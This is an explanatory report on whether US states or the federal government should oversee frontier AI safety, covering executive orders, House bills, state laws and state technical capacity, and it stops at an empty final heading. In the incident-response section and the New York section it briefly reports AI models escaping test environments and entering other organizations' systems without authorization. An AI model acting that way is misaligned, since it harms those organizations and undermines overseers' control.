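# Handing AI Safety Oversight to State Governments with Unequal Technical Capacity

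## What it means to hand AI safety oversight to the states

AI safety oversight is government work to check that artificial intelligence systems do not cause serious harm. Officials learn of accidents, tell developers what the law requires, and penalize those who break it. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and some states have started doing this work themselves. California, New York and Illinois have gone furthest, with laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

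States are not equally equipped to oversee AI safety. Checking a frontier developer takes technical capacity, meaning skilled staff, money, legal powers, and access to the developer's systems. A state with a large budget and a local AI industry starts from a much stronger position than a small rural one. Yet people use the same models in both, and a failure that one state's officials miss can hurt residents of all the others.

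### Devolution, delegation and preemption

Devolution means moving responsibility for a public task from the national government to a lower level, such as a state. The United Kingdom did this in 1998, when Parliament passed the Scotland Act and moved health, education and much else to a new parliament in Edinburgh. The Act listed the powers that the UK Parliament kept.

Devolution by default happens when the national government does little about a problem and states take it up one at a time, without any law transferring responsibility to them. For example, California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when their personal data had leaked. Congress never passed a general equivalent, and by 2018 all fifty states had laws of their own.

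In delegation, the national government transfers a task to a state by law, sets conditions the state must meet, and keeps a way to take the task back. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, for example, a state may run its own workplace safety inspection program if its standards are at least as effective as the federal ones. The federal agency pays part of the cost, monitors the program and can withdraw its approval. States choose whether to join, because the Constitution bars Congress from ordering state officials to run a federal program.

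Preemption takes power away from the states by letting national law override or block state law on the same subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services. Congress can set either a federal ceiling, which forbids states to go beyond the national rule, or a federal floor, which overrides only state rules weaker than the national one. Much of the current argument in Congress over AI is about which of these to set.

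For a state official, the practical difference between delegation and devolution by default is that delegation comes with a federal statute. The statute sets conditions for the state and the terms on which the federal government may step in, and it often provides some money. Without one, the state has to set its own standards and find its own budget, and no federal agency has a duty to take over if the state does the job badly.

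### The three tasks

Three tasks make up the work that states are taking on: incident response, guidance and enforcement.

In incident response, an office receives a report of a failure or near miss, judges how serious it is, works out what happened, warns others who may be at risk, and checks that the developer has fixed the fault. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, after reaching the internet from test environments. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. An official who reads such a report needs the skill to judge whether the developer's explanation is right, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

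Guidance turns a statute's general language into instructions a company can follow. It ranges from binding regulations to published answers to common questions. A House draft from June 2026 defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That is fairly precise for a statute, but someone still has to explain which tests a developer should run to determine whether a risk is foreseeable, and what counts as an adequate record of the result.

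Enforcement means finding violations and making developers correct them or pay for them. Officials demand documents, interview employees, hire experts, negotiate settlements and go to court. In most states, the attorney general usually does this work. The House draft would make developers liable for up to $1 million per day for violating its safety requirements, and a company facing that much liability would probably contest every technical fact.

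The federal and state governments can divide these tasks. A national agency could write the rules while state attorneys general enforce them, or a state could receive incident reports and send them to a federal laboratory for analysis. Several of the federal proposals below would divide the tasks in similar ways.

### The federal record since December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump called in it for one "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one relies on pressure from several directions:

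- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The possible grounds include that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations already preempt it.
- **Money.** The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, the part not meant for building networks. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. A state that already had such a law could then qualify by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period.
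- **Federal rules.** The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

A year later these measures have had little legal effect. On June 14, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld any money. However, the chronology in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) includes a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced that law in May, before any court ruled, so the administration's legal theory is untested on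 either account.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on its statement. The draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning the state law would give way even though Congress never expressly overrode it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal. The White House had also sent Congress a legislative framework in March, asking for the preemption statute that the president could not enact himself. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted.

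Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

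States have almost no place in this arrangement. The order mentions them once, alongside rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, as recipients of help in getting cybersecurity tools. It provides for sharing test results with developers and researchers, but not with state regulators. The administration had also kept the voluntary framework confidential at least until September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A state agency that wanted to fit its own guidance to the federal reviews therefore had no text to work from.

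Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. State laws on the use or deployment of AI would stand. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, lists the draft's main provisions on frontier AI as transparency, reporting of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and independent verification organizations.

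Trahan's office wrote that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. But state attorneys general would have the power to enforce the new federal standards, so the draft somewhat resembles delegation, with Congress setting the rules and states helping to enforce them. Each attorney general would have the same authority, regardless of how many technical staff the office has.

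Both sponsors had invited changes to the text, and on July 23 they introduced the frontier portion as a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to the June draft. The sponsors' summary describes its aim as uniform national standards that avoid a patchwork of state regulation, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, or state purchasing. This is much narrower than what the White House has sought, but the three areas are the core of the state frontier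 laws.

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed on four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

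The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as making industry self-regulation the official response to a run of safety failures. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke that day of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) describes enforcement as an open question. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. None of the four layers requires a government inspector, federal or state.

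Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. As of November 29, no preemption statute had passed. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption," under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. That would reverse the bill's effect on an ambitious state, but the outline doesn't settle who decides whether one law is more protective than another. The comparison would be unclear if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but lighter audits than the federal act. Any bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state patchwork to outlast the election but says the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

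### Why this is mostly devolution by default

Nothing in that record transfers oversight to the states. Congress has not assigned them oversight of frontier models, set conditions for doing it well, paid for it, or kept a power to take it back. The December order was an attempt to stop them. States moved into the field because no binding federal safety law displaced them, which makes the American case devolution by default.

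There are some exceptions to this default. The federal government has kept the testing of cyber capabilities for itself, and in the June order Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. If the House draft's enforcement clause became law, that part of the work would move toward delegation. The default is also contested. A state that hires engineers to carry out its frontier law is spending money on a power that a court or Congress may remove, a risk states did not face to the same degree with data breaches.

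The state laws all require developers of the most advanced models to write protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and to report serious safety incidents. California and New York passed theirs in 2025. In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that borrowed from both and also requires an independent auditor to review whether developers comply with their own policies. ABC News reported that the bill had nearly unanimous support from both parties.

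### The case for one national policy and the case for state action

The White House argues that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that this weakens the United States in its race with China. It also objects that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws can reach beyond state borders. The start-up argument has less force against the frontier laws, which cover only developers of large, advanced models. The argument about borders is stronger, because developers generally offer one model to the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting terms for people who cannot vote for its legislature. The concern about many different regimes also has some basis, since legislators introduced more state AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors.

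Governors who have signed frontier laws answer that there is no national policy to undercut. When Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she said that the federal government was lagging and had failed to put sensible protections in place. Similarly, Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. However, several governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader AI bills as too onerous for the industry, and the laws that passed are narrower as a result.

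Much of the disagreement depends on whether voluntary commitments fill the gap. The September accord covers some of the same ground as the state laws, including outside audits, so if companies keep to it, a state statute adds less than its supporters suppose. If a company does not, the accord has no penalty, and a state attorney general may be the only official with a frontier safety law to enforce. The White House case is also stronger against states writing their own rules than against states enforcing a shared one. Conflicting state rules can make it impossible for a developer to comply with all of them. Enforcement of one rule by several attorneys general, which the House draft allows, is a smaller burden.

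## Deciding which tasks belong at which level

The June House draft would have Congress write the rules for frontier developers and let state attorneys general help enforce them. Whether such a split makes sense depends on the task. Economists have studied how to divide tasks among levels of government for decades under the name fiscal federalism, mostly for public services such as parks and schools. Wallace Oates (2002) applies the same reasoning to regulation in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*. His guideline is to give each task to the lowest level of government whose territory covers both its benefits and its costs, though he warns that a service can be local in one country and national in another.

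### Oates's decentralization theorem

The rule of thumb rests on a result that Oates published in 1972, the decentralization theorem. It compares two ways of providing a public service. Either each state provides the level that suits its own residents best, or the national government provides one level everywhere. State provision makes people better off in total if four premises hold:

- People in different states want different amounts of the service.
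- There are no spillovers, meaning that each state's service affects only its own residents.
- The national government provides the same amount everywhere.
- The national government cannot provide the service more cheaply than the states can.

The proof is that when two states want different amounts, any single national amount is wrong for at least one of them. Separate amounts suit both, and the other premises rule out any benefit of a single amount that could make up for the mismatch. If the states wanted the same amount, the two arrangements would do equally well.

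Oates gives two reasons to expect a national government to provide public services uniformly. National officials rarely know what people want in each place. Even when they know, political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one state more than another. Uniformity is less of a drawback for a frontier model, because the model is generally the same in every state.

Spillovers are the more serious problem for the theorem. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) explains that a state considering only its own residents will provide too little of a service that also helps its neighbors. The national government can take over the task, or it can leave the task with the states and pay part of their costs through a matching grant, which should cover a larger share when more of the benefit goes to other states. The paper also describes a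 few models in which states reach the efficient level by themselves, for example by making voluntary payments to each other to prevent unwanted migration, but it treats these models as exceptions. The migration example may not apply to AI oversight, since few people are likely to move to another state because of it.

### When the national government can treat states differently

National governments sometimes treat places differently, as when Congress pays for more highways in some states than in others. So Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, do not assume that a national government provides the same level of a public good everywhere. A well-meaning national planner who could set the level for each state would match local wishes and account for spillovers, leaving no reason to prefer the states. Besley and Coate therefore base their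 case for the states on politics.

In their model, a legislature of locally elected representatives decides how much of a public service each district gets, and taxpayers everywhere share the bill. Each district pays only part of the cost of its own service, so it wants more than it would buy with its own money. If a narrow majority controls the legislature, it gives its own districts too much and the others too little. If the representatives cooperate, voters try to gain an advantage by electing people who favor more public spending than the voters do, and total spending is too high.

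Strong spillovers reduce this conflict, because people then benefit from what other states receive. Besley and Coate's conclusion is close to Oates's. State provision is better when spillovers are weak, and national provision is generally better when they are strong. The two models differ most clearly when the states are identical. In that case, even a tiny spillover makes national provision better under Oates's assumptions, but in Besley and Coate's model the spillover has to be large enough to outweigh the political problems caused by shared funding.

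The model is about public spending, so it fits some oversight tasks better than others. Members of Congress could steer a federal testing laboratory or inspection grants toward their own states, but not a deadline for reporting incidents, which applies to developers wherever they are. The greater political risk for such rules is that Congress passes nothing.

### States as laboratories

The theorem assumes that governments know what they are providing and what it is worth. A separate argument for state action is that nobody yet knows which policy works, and states can try different ones. Oates quotes James Bryce, who wrote in 1888 that a federal system lets people try experiments that would be unsafe in a large centralized country. Justice Louis Brandeis similarly wrote in a 1932 dissent, the origin of the phrase "laboratories of democracy", that a state could try new policies "without risk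 to the rest of the country". According to Oates, several national policies in the United States began as successful state or local ones.

One objection to this argument is that a national government can also experiment, by trying different rules in different regions. Another is that states have a reason to wait, because the state that tries a new policy suffers the harm if the policy fails, while the others can copy whatever works without taking that risk.

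The biggest difficulty for AI safety is measuring the results. States could compare reporting forms or audit procedures within a few years, because they would see how many usable reports each one produced. They cannot easily compare rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. If two states have different rules and neither suffers a catastrophe, officials cannot tell from the record which rule was better. Brandeis's condition also fails for frontier models, since a state that lets a dangerous model through puts the rest of the country at risk.

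The laboratories argument is therefore stronger for procedures than for the level of safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, says that states can pioneer new policies while working toward harmonization with each other. It describes harmonization as critical to reducing the burden on developers.

### A worked illustration

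The following example shows how differences between states trade off against spillovers. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real states.

States A and B each choose a level of AI oversight. Residents of A value a unit of oversight at home at 10, and residents of B value one at 6. Oversight in one state also protects people in the other, who get a share k of the value of a unit at home. A unit in B is therefore worth 10k to residents of A, and a unit in A is worth 6k to residents of B. Providing q units costs q²/2, so the next unit costs about q.

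If each state considers only its own residents, it adds oversight until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to them. A stops at 10 units and B at 6. Counting the benefits to both states, the best levels are 10 + 6k in A and 6 + 10k in B. A falls short of its best level by 6k and B by 10k. Missing the best level by d units loses d²/2, so the total loss from state choice is:

(6k)²/2 + (10k)²/2 = 68k²

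Now suppose the national government sets one level for both states. The best single level is the average of the two best levels, 8 + 8k. This is too low for A and too high for B, in each case by 2(1 − k). The total loss from the uniform rule is:

[2(1 − k)]²/2 + [2(1 − k)]²/2 = 4(1 − k)²

State choice is better when k is below about 0.195, and the uniform rule is better above that. When k is 0.1, state choice loses 0.68 and the uniform rule loses 3.24. When k is 0.5, state choice loses 17 and the uniform rule loses 1.

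Almost three-quarters of the loss from state choice comes from B. Its residents have no reason to pay for more oversight, and the people left unprotected live in A. For an official in A, B's choices can matter more than small improvements at home.

Larger spillovers always strengthen the case for the national government in this example, but not in every model. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) describes conditions under which larger spillovers make state provision look better compared with national provision, because states are spending more than the national government would.

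### Adding unequal capacity

The example so far assumes that each state gets all the oversight it pays for. Suppose instead that B pays for 6 units but delivers only 3, perhaps because its staff cannot evaluate the technical evidence that developers send them. When k is 0.1, each missing unit would have been worth 6 to residents of B and 1 to residents of A, so the shortfall of three units adds 21 to the loss under state choice. If the national government delivers in full, the uniform rule is now much better than state choice.

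| Share of value that spills over (k) | Loss if states choose and both deliver in full | Loss if states choose and B delivers half | Loss under a uniform national rule, delivered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 21.68 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 50 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the national government delivers all of the uniform level it pays for. When k is 0.1, a national shortfall of about 12 percent in both states is enough to make state choice better again, even though B delivers only half. When k is 0.5, it takes a shortfall of about 17 percent.

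A national rule can also depend on the same weak state office. If the national government sets the uniform level but B's staff carry it out, and they still deliver only half of what is paid for, the loss is about 34 when k is 0.1 and 67 when k is 0.5. Both are worse than leaving the states to choose, because more money goes through an office that wastes half of it. The House draft would have this problem wherever an attorney general's office lacked technical staff. A common standard does not solve a capacity problem unless someone also improves the office or does the work for it.

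The national government may also do nothing. In the example, having no oversight anywhere loses about 81 when k is 0.1 and 145 when k is 0.5, far more than state choice loses even when B is weak. Of these comparisons, this one is closest to the current American situation, since Congress has passed no frontier safety law. An official who believes a task belongs at the national level can still have good reason to do it at the state level until the national government takes it on.

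Weak capacity does not always justify national funding either. Besfamille and Bellofatto (2023) model regions that differ in their ability to deliver projects, and compare national bailouts for unfinished projects with making regions finish them using local taxes. In their model, local financing can be better only if administrative capacity is low enough. They compare two ways of paying for regional projects, so their result does not settle whether the regions should be in charge.

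### Evidence from environmental regulation

Economists have estimated both kinds of loss for air pollution. In *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, Banzhaf and Chupp (2010) simulated the US electricity sector to compare state and national policies with an ideal policy that sets a different pollution price in each state. States acting in their own interest lost 31.5 percent of the possible benefits, while a uniform national price lost 0.2 percent.

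Their summary for VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, explains why the gap is so large. On average, only 16 percent of the benefit of cutting pollution stays within the state that makes the cut, so states set their prices far too low. The uniform price for sulfur dioxide, $3,912 per ton, was also wrong for most states, since the ideal price ranged from $1,091 in Maine to $6,199 in California. But around the uniform price, further cuts quickly become expensive, so power plants would cut about the same amount even if the price were somewhat off.

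Drinking water is the opposite case, because its quality affects almost no one except the people who drink it. Local governments therefore have good reason to choose the right standard. Banzhaf and Chupp cite an estimate that uniform federal standards cost some households in small communities as much as $774 a year.

The air pollution study simulates governments that carry out their policies perfectly, so it leaves out the capacity problem. In the simulation, states acting selfishly still achieved $40.9 billion of a possible $59.7 billion in annual net benefits, compared with having no pollution control. State policy was worse because states were the wrong level of government for the task, but it was still better than no policy.

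### Applying the test to AI oversight

Failures of frontier models are more like air pollution than contaminated drinking water, because the harm can cross state lines. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon or breaks into computer networks, the victims could be in any state. California has about 12 percent of the US population, so if the harm were spread evenly, the state would bear about an eighth of it while paying the full cost of its own oversight. A small state's share would be below 1 percent. National testing would also cost less, because one laboratory can test a model and share the results with every state, while fifty separate laboratories would repeat much of the same work.

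States may do more to protect outsiders than Oates's theory assumes. The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts deaths and property damage in its definition of catastrophic risk without requiring them to happen in California. But a broad definition costs the state little, while hiring another investigator costs California taxpayers money and mostly protects people elsewhere. The state's budget is therefore a better place than its definitions to look for the underprovision that Oates's theory predicts.

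The three tasks of oversight do not all belong at the same level:

- **Incident response** divides fairly naturally. Working out why a frontier model failed is national work, because every state needs the answer. If the failure shuts down a hospital or a water system, though, state and local emergency staff have to deal with the consequences, and they know the place better than a federal agency does.
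- **Guidance** for frontier developers has a strong case for being national, since a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. Guidance for a state's own agencies on buying and using AI can differ more, because the agencies' needs differ and their choices mostly affect the state's own residents.
- **Enforcement** against a frontier developer benefits the whole country, while the state that brings the case pays for the lawyers and experts. The theory therefore predicts too little of it if each state acts alone. But several enforcers are useful when one of them may be unwilling or unable to act.

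If a city's chatbot gives wrong advice about building permits, most of the people it misleads live in that city and can hold its officials responsible. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) examines thirty cases of government AI use and finds that cities mostly use it for everyday operations and services to residents. Federal agencies more often use it for surveillance and enforcement. States are in between, and some of their systems help control access to welfare benefits. Dedyaev chose the cases to look for patterns, so they can't be used to estimate how common each use is.

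Even so, some of the risk from a city's tool extends beyond that city. Dedyaev notes that governments rely heavily on private vendors, and a vendor may sell the same faulty product to hundreds of cities. Local governments also have limited capacity to check what they buy. A reasonable division would let each city decide whether and how to use a tool, while a state or national office tests products that many cities use. The European Union also divides AI oversight by type of system. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other AI.

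### California's bar on local rules

California has already applied part of this reasoning within its own borders. SB 53 preempts any rule that a city, county or other local agency adopted on or after January 1, 2025, if the rule is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and their management of catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, therefore cannot write its own catastrophic risk rules for them. The narrow wording does not mention a city's rules for its own use of AI.

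The welfare argument supports barring local rules, because a city contains an even smaller share of the people at risk than the state does, and few cities could afford the staff to check a frontier developer's work. Legislators also had a political reason. The bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the bar among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits.

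Because California barred its cities from making their own AI safety rules, it cannot easily argue against federal preemption by claiming that rules should always come from the government closest to the people. It can more convincingly point out that it set up state oversight in place of local rules. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, assigns a state office to review the reports, and lets the attorney general sue for violations. A federal law that blocked state rules without assigning comparable work to a federal agency would remove oversight instead of moving it to a higher level.

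SB 53 also allows one task, incident reporting, to move to the federal level. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers can then comply with the state requirement by meeting the federal standard, even if it does not require them to send reports to California. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

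## Measuring whether a state can do the work

In the two-state example, state B paid for six units of oversight and delivered three. No real state publishes figures like these, so an official who wants to know whether a state can oversee a frontier developer has to infer this from what can be measured, such as how many engineers the state employs or how long it takes to follow up an incident report.

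Technical capacity has at least six parts, and a state can be strong in some and weak in others.

| Part of capacity | What to check |
|---|---|
| Specialist staff | How many employees have built, tested or attacked AI models themselves |
| Budget | Annual money for AI oversight alone, separate from the agency's total |
| Pay | The state's salary for a specialist compared with a developer's offer for similar work |
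| Legal power | Which documents and answers the state can demand, and the penalty for refusing |
| Access to models and computing | Whether state staff can test a developer's model, and on whose machines |
| Speed | Time from passing a law to hiring staff, and from receiving a report to questioning the developer |

Incident response depends most on specialist staff and speed, and reproducing a failure also requires access to the model. A state can take longer to write guidance and can borrow expertise from universities or other governments, but it needs legal power to issue rules. Enforcement requires lawyers, the power to obtain documents, and a budget that lasts through years of litigation. An attorney general can hire technical experts for a single case, so a state may be able to sue a developer even if it can't tell whether an incident report is accurate.

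### California's staff and budget

California publishes detailed staffing figures for its frontier AI law, SB 53. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget would give the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) two positions and $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Cal OES would use them to set up one channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and another for developers to submit confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Starting in 2027, the office must also publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

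Cal OES has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget, but most of the money is for grants and disaster funding. The same budget would give it three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The administration told the committee that the legislature's earlier fiscal analysis left out Cal OES's costs because SB 53 was amended late.

According to a California Assembly bill analysis, amendments removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from the public disclosure requirements. Developers send summaries of those assessments to Cal OES in confidence, so outside researchers cannot catch a mistake that its small team misses.

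The California Department of Justice would get eight positions and $2.2 million to carry out SB 53. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature lists attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, along with outside consultants. None of these job titles requires knowing how to evaluate an AI model, though some of the IT specialists may know how. Legislators apparently saw a gap in expertise. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have the department recruit or train people with AI expertise and report on the work each year. Two policy committees had approved the bill with no votes against.

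These figures are proposals, and in March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both SB 53 items open for a later decision. The figures also reflect California's priorities as much as its ability. Its Department of Justice has 6,093 positions and expected to spend $34 million in 2025–26 on legal fights with the federal government. The state could afford an AI team much larger than ten positions. In a poorer state, a team of ten might be close to the limit.

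### Pay and recruitment

The Cal OES proposal comes to $309,000 per position, which has to cover salaries, benefits and running costs. Frontier developers commonly advertise salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus company shares. A state cannot match this under ordinary civil service pay scales, so it has to find people who want the work for reasons other than pay.

Some AI experts do take jobs in state government. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that one of its writers, Michael Chen, has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES. But AI companies also hire these experts. Another of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. The report describes SB 53 as trusting developers, who hold much of the relevant expertise, to design their own safety practices, while public bodies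 verify the results. That verification is difficult if the few people who could do it work for the developers.

Two useful measures of a state's capacity are the number of specialists relative to the reports they have to read, and how many of those specialists could do the same job at a developer. Vacancy rates are a poor guide because an agency with two AI positions, both filled, has no vacancies even if it needs twenty people.

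Limited access to models also restricts what a state can test. SB 53 gives California documents about a model and reports of its failures, but it does not set up a state program for testing models before release. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the law also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Computing power would help state staff test models that anyone can download, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model.

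### New York's DIGIT office

New York chose to create a new office for its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In January 2026, a month after signing the act, Governor Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, known as DIGIT. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) places DIGIT inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

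DIGIT made its first full-time hire on September 21, 2026, nine months after the signing and just over three months before enforcement was due to begin. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, identifies the new deputy director as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. That background suits registering developers and writing rules, but the office would have to look elsewhere for the skills to work out why a model broke out of a test environment.

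Large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours and send it an assessment of catastrophic risks every quarter. If six developers register, the office will receive 24 assessments a year, plus any incident reports. It must also publish annual reports on frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law.

The team may be larger than the one announced hire, because the department can lend it DIGIT staff and may have hired others since. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. New York's legal powers are more developed than its known staffing. The department can regulate developers through rulemaking, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), so it can adjust requirements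 without waiting for the legislature.

### What state security chiefs report

The broadest recent data on technical staff in state government concern cybersecurity. Every two years, the consulting firm Deloitte and the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) survey the officials in charge of protecting states' computer systems. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026) is based on a 54-question survey sent out in late October 2025. Security chiefs from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands responded.

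Only 22 percent of the chiefs surveyed said their staff had the required competencies, down from 47 percent in 2024. Eight of 51 reported significant gaps. Sixteen percent reported a budget cut, compared with none two years earlier. Meanwhile, the share responsible for overseeing how state agencies adopt emerging technologies rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2026.

State chief information security officers also became much less confident that their state's information was secure. In 2022, 48 percent were very or extremely confident. By 2026 that share had fallen to 22 percent according to the study, or 26 percent according to Deloitte's press release, *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026).

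The share of state security chiefs who named a lack of available professionals as a top barrier fell from 50 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2026, but inadequate staffing remained a leading concern. Deloitte and NASCIO suggest that the candidates now exist but states lack the approved positions and money to hire them. More states are also dropping four-year degree requirements. This improvement in hiring may not carry over to AI oversight, because far fewer people know how to evaluate a frontier model than how to run a security operations center.

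The survey has other limits as a measure of capacity for AI oversight. The chiefs assess their own offices, and an official who wants a larger budget has a reason to report shortages. The published results do not rank the states, so they cannot show whether the eight respondents with significant gaps come from small or poor ones. Protecting a state's own network is also a different job from checking a private developer's safety claims. The two jobs overlap most in incident response, where staff have to sort urgent reports from minor ones and reconstruct what happened. If most states say they are short of the skills to handle incidents on their own networks, few are likely to have staff to spare for AI incidents.

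### Legislatures and attorney general offices

Political scientists often measure a legislature's resources with Peverill Squire's index, which compares a state legislature with Congress on members' pay, days in session and staff per member. The score is the average of the three ratios, so a legislature that matched Congress on all of them would score 1. California has long ranked at the top and New Hampshire at the bottom.

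The time a legislature spends in session matters for AI oversight because AI laws can become outdated quickly. California's legislature works full time. West Virginia's regular session lasts 60 days a year and Utah's 45, while the Texas legislature meets for 140 days every two years. If a serious gap in a Texas law were found in July 2027, legislators would have to wait until January 2029 to fix it, unless the governor called a special session.

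But the index covers the people who write laws, not the agencies that carry them out. California's legislature has the most staff by this measure, yet its fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out the agency that receives the incident reports.

The size of an attorney general's office is hard to interpret because much of the office may do unrelated work. Just over half of the California Department of Justice's $1.3 billion budget pays for legal services. The rest supports law enforcement and criminal justice databases, and the department also runs forensic laboratories. The Texas attorney general's office runs the state's child support program. A better indicator is the number of lawyers and technical staff available for a complex case against a technology company.

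In another California budget item, the department asked for two attorneys, a legal secretary and money for consultants, including software experts, to pursue illegal online gambling. It expects that team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people working on SB 53 could pursue a few cases at once, and developers would release several generations of models before a court decided any of the cases.

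### Why some states produce more AI bills

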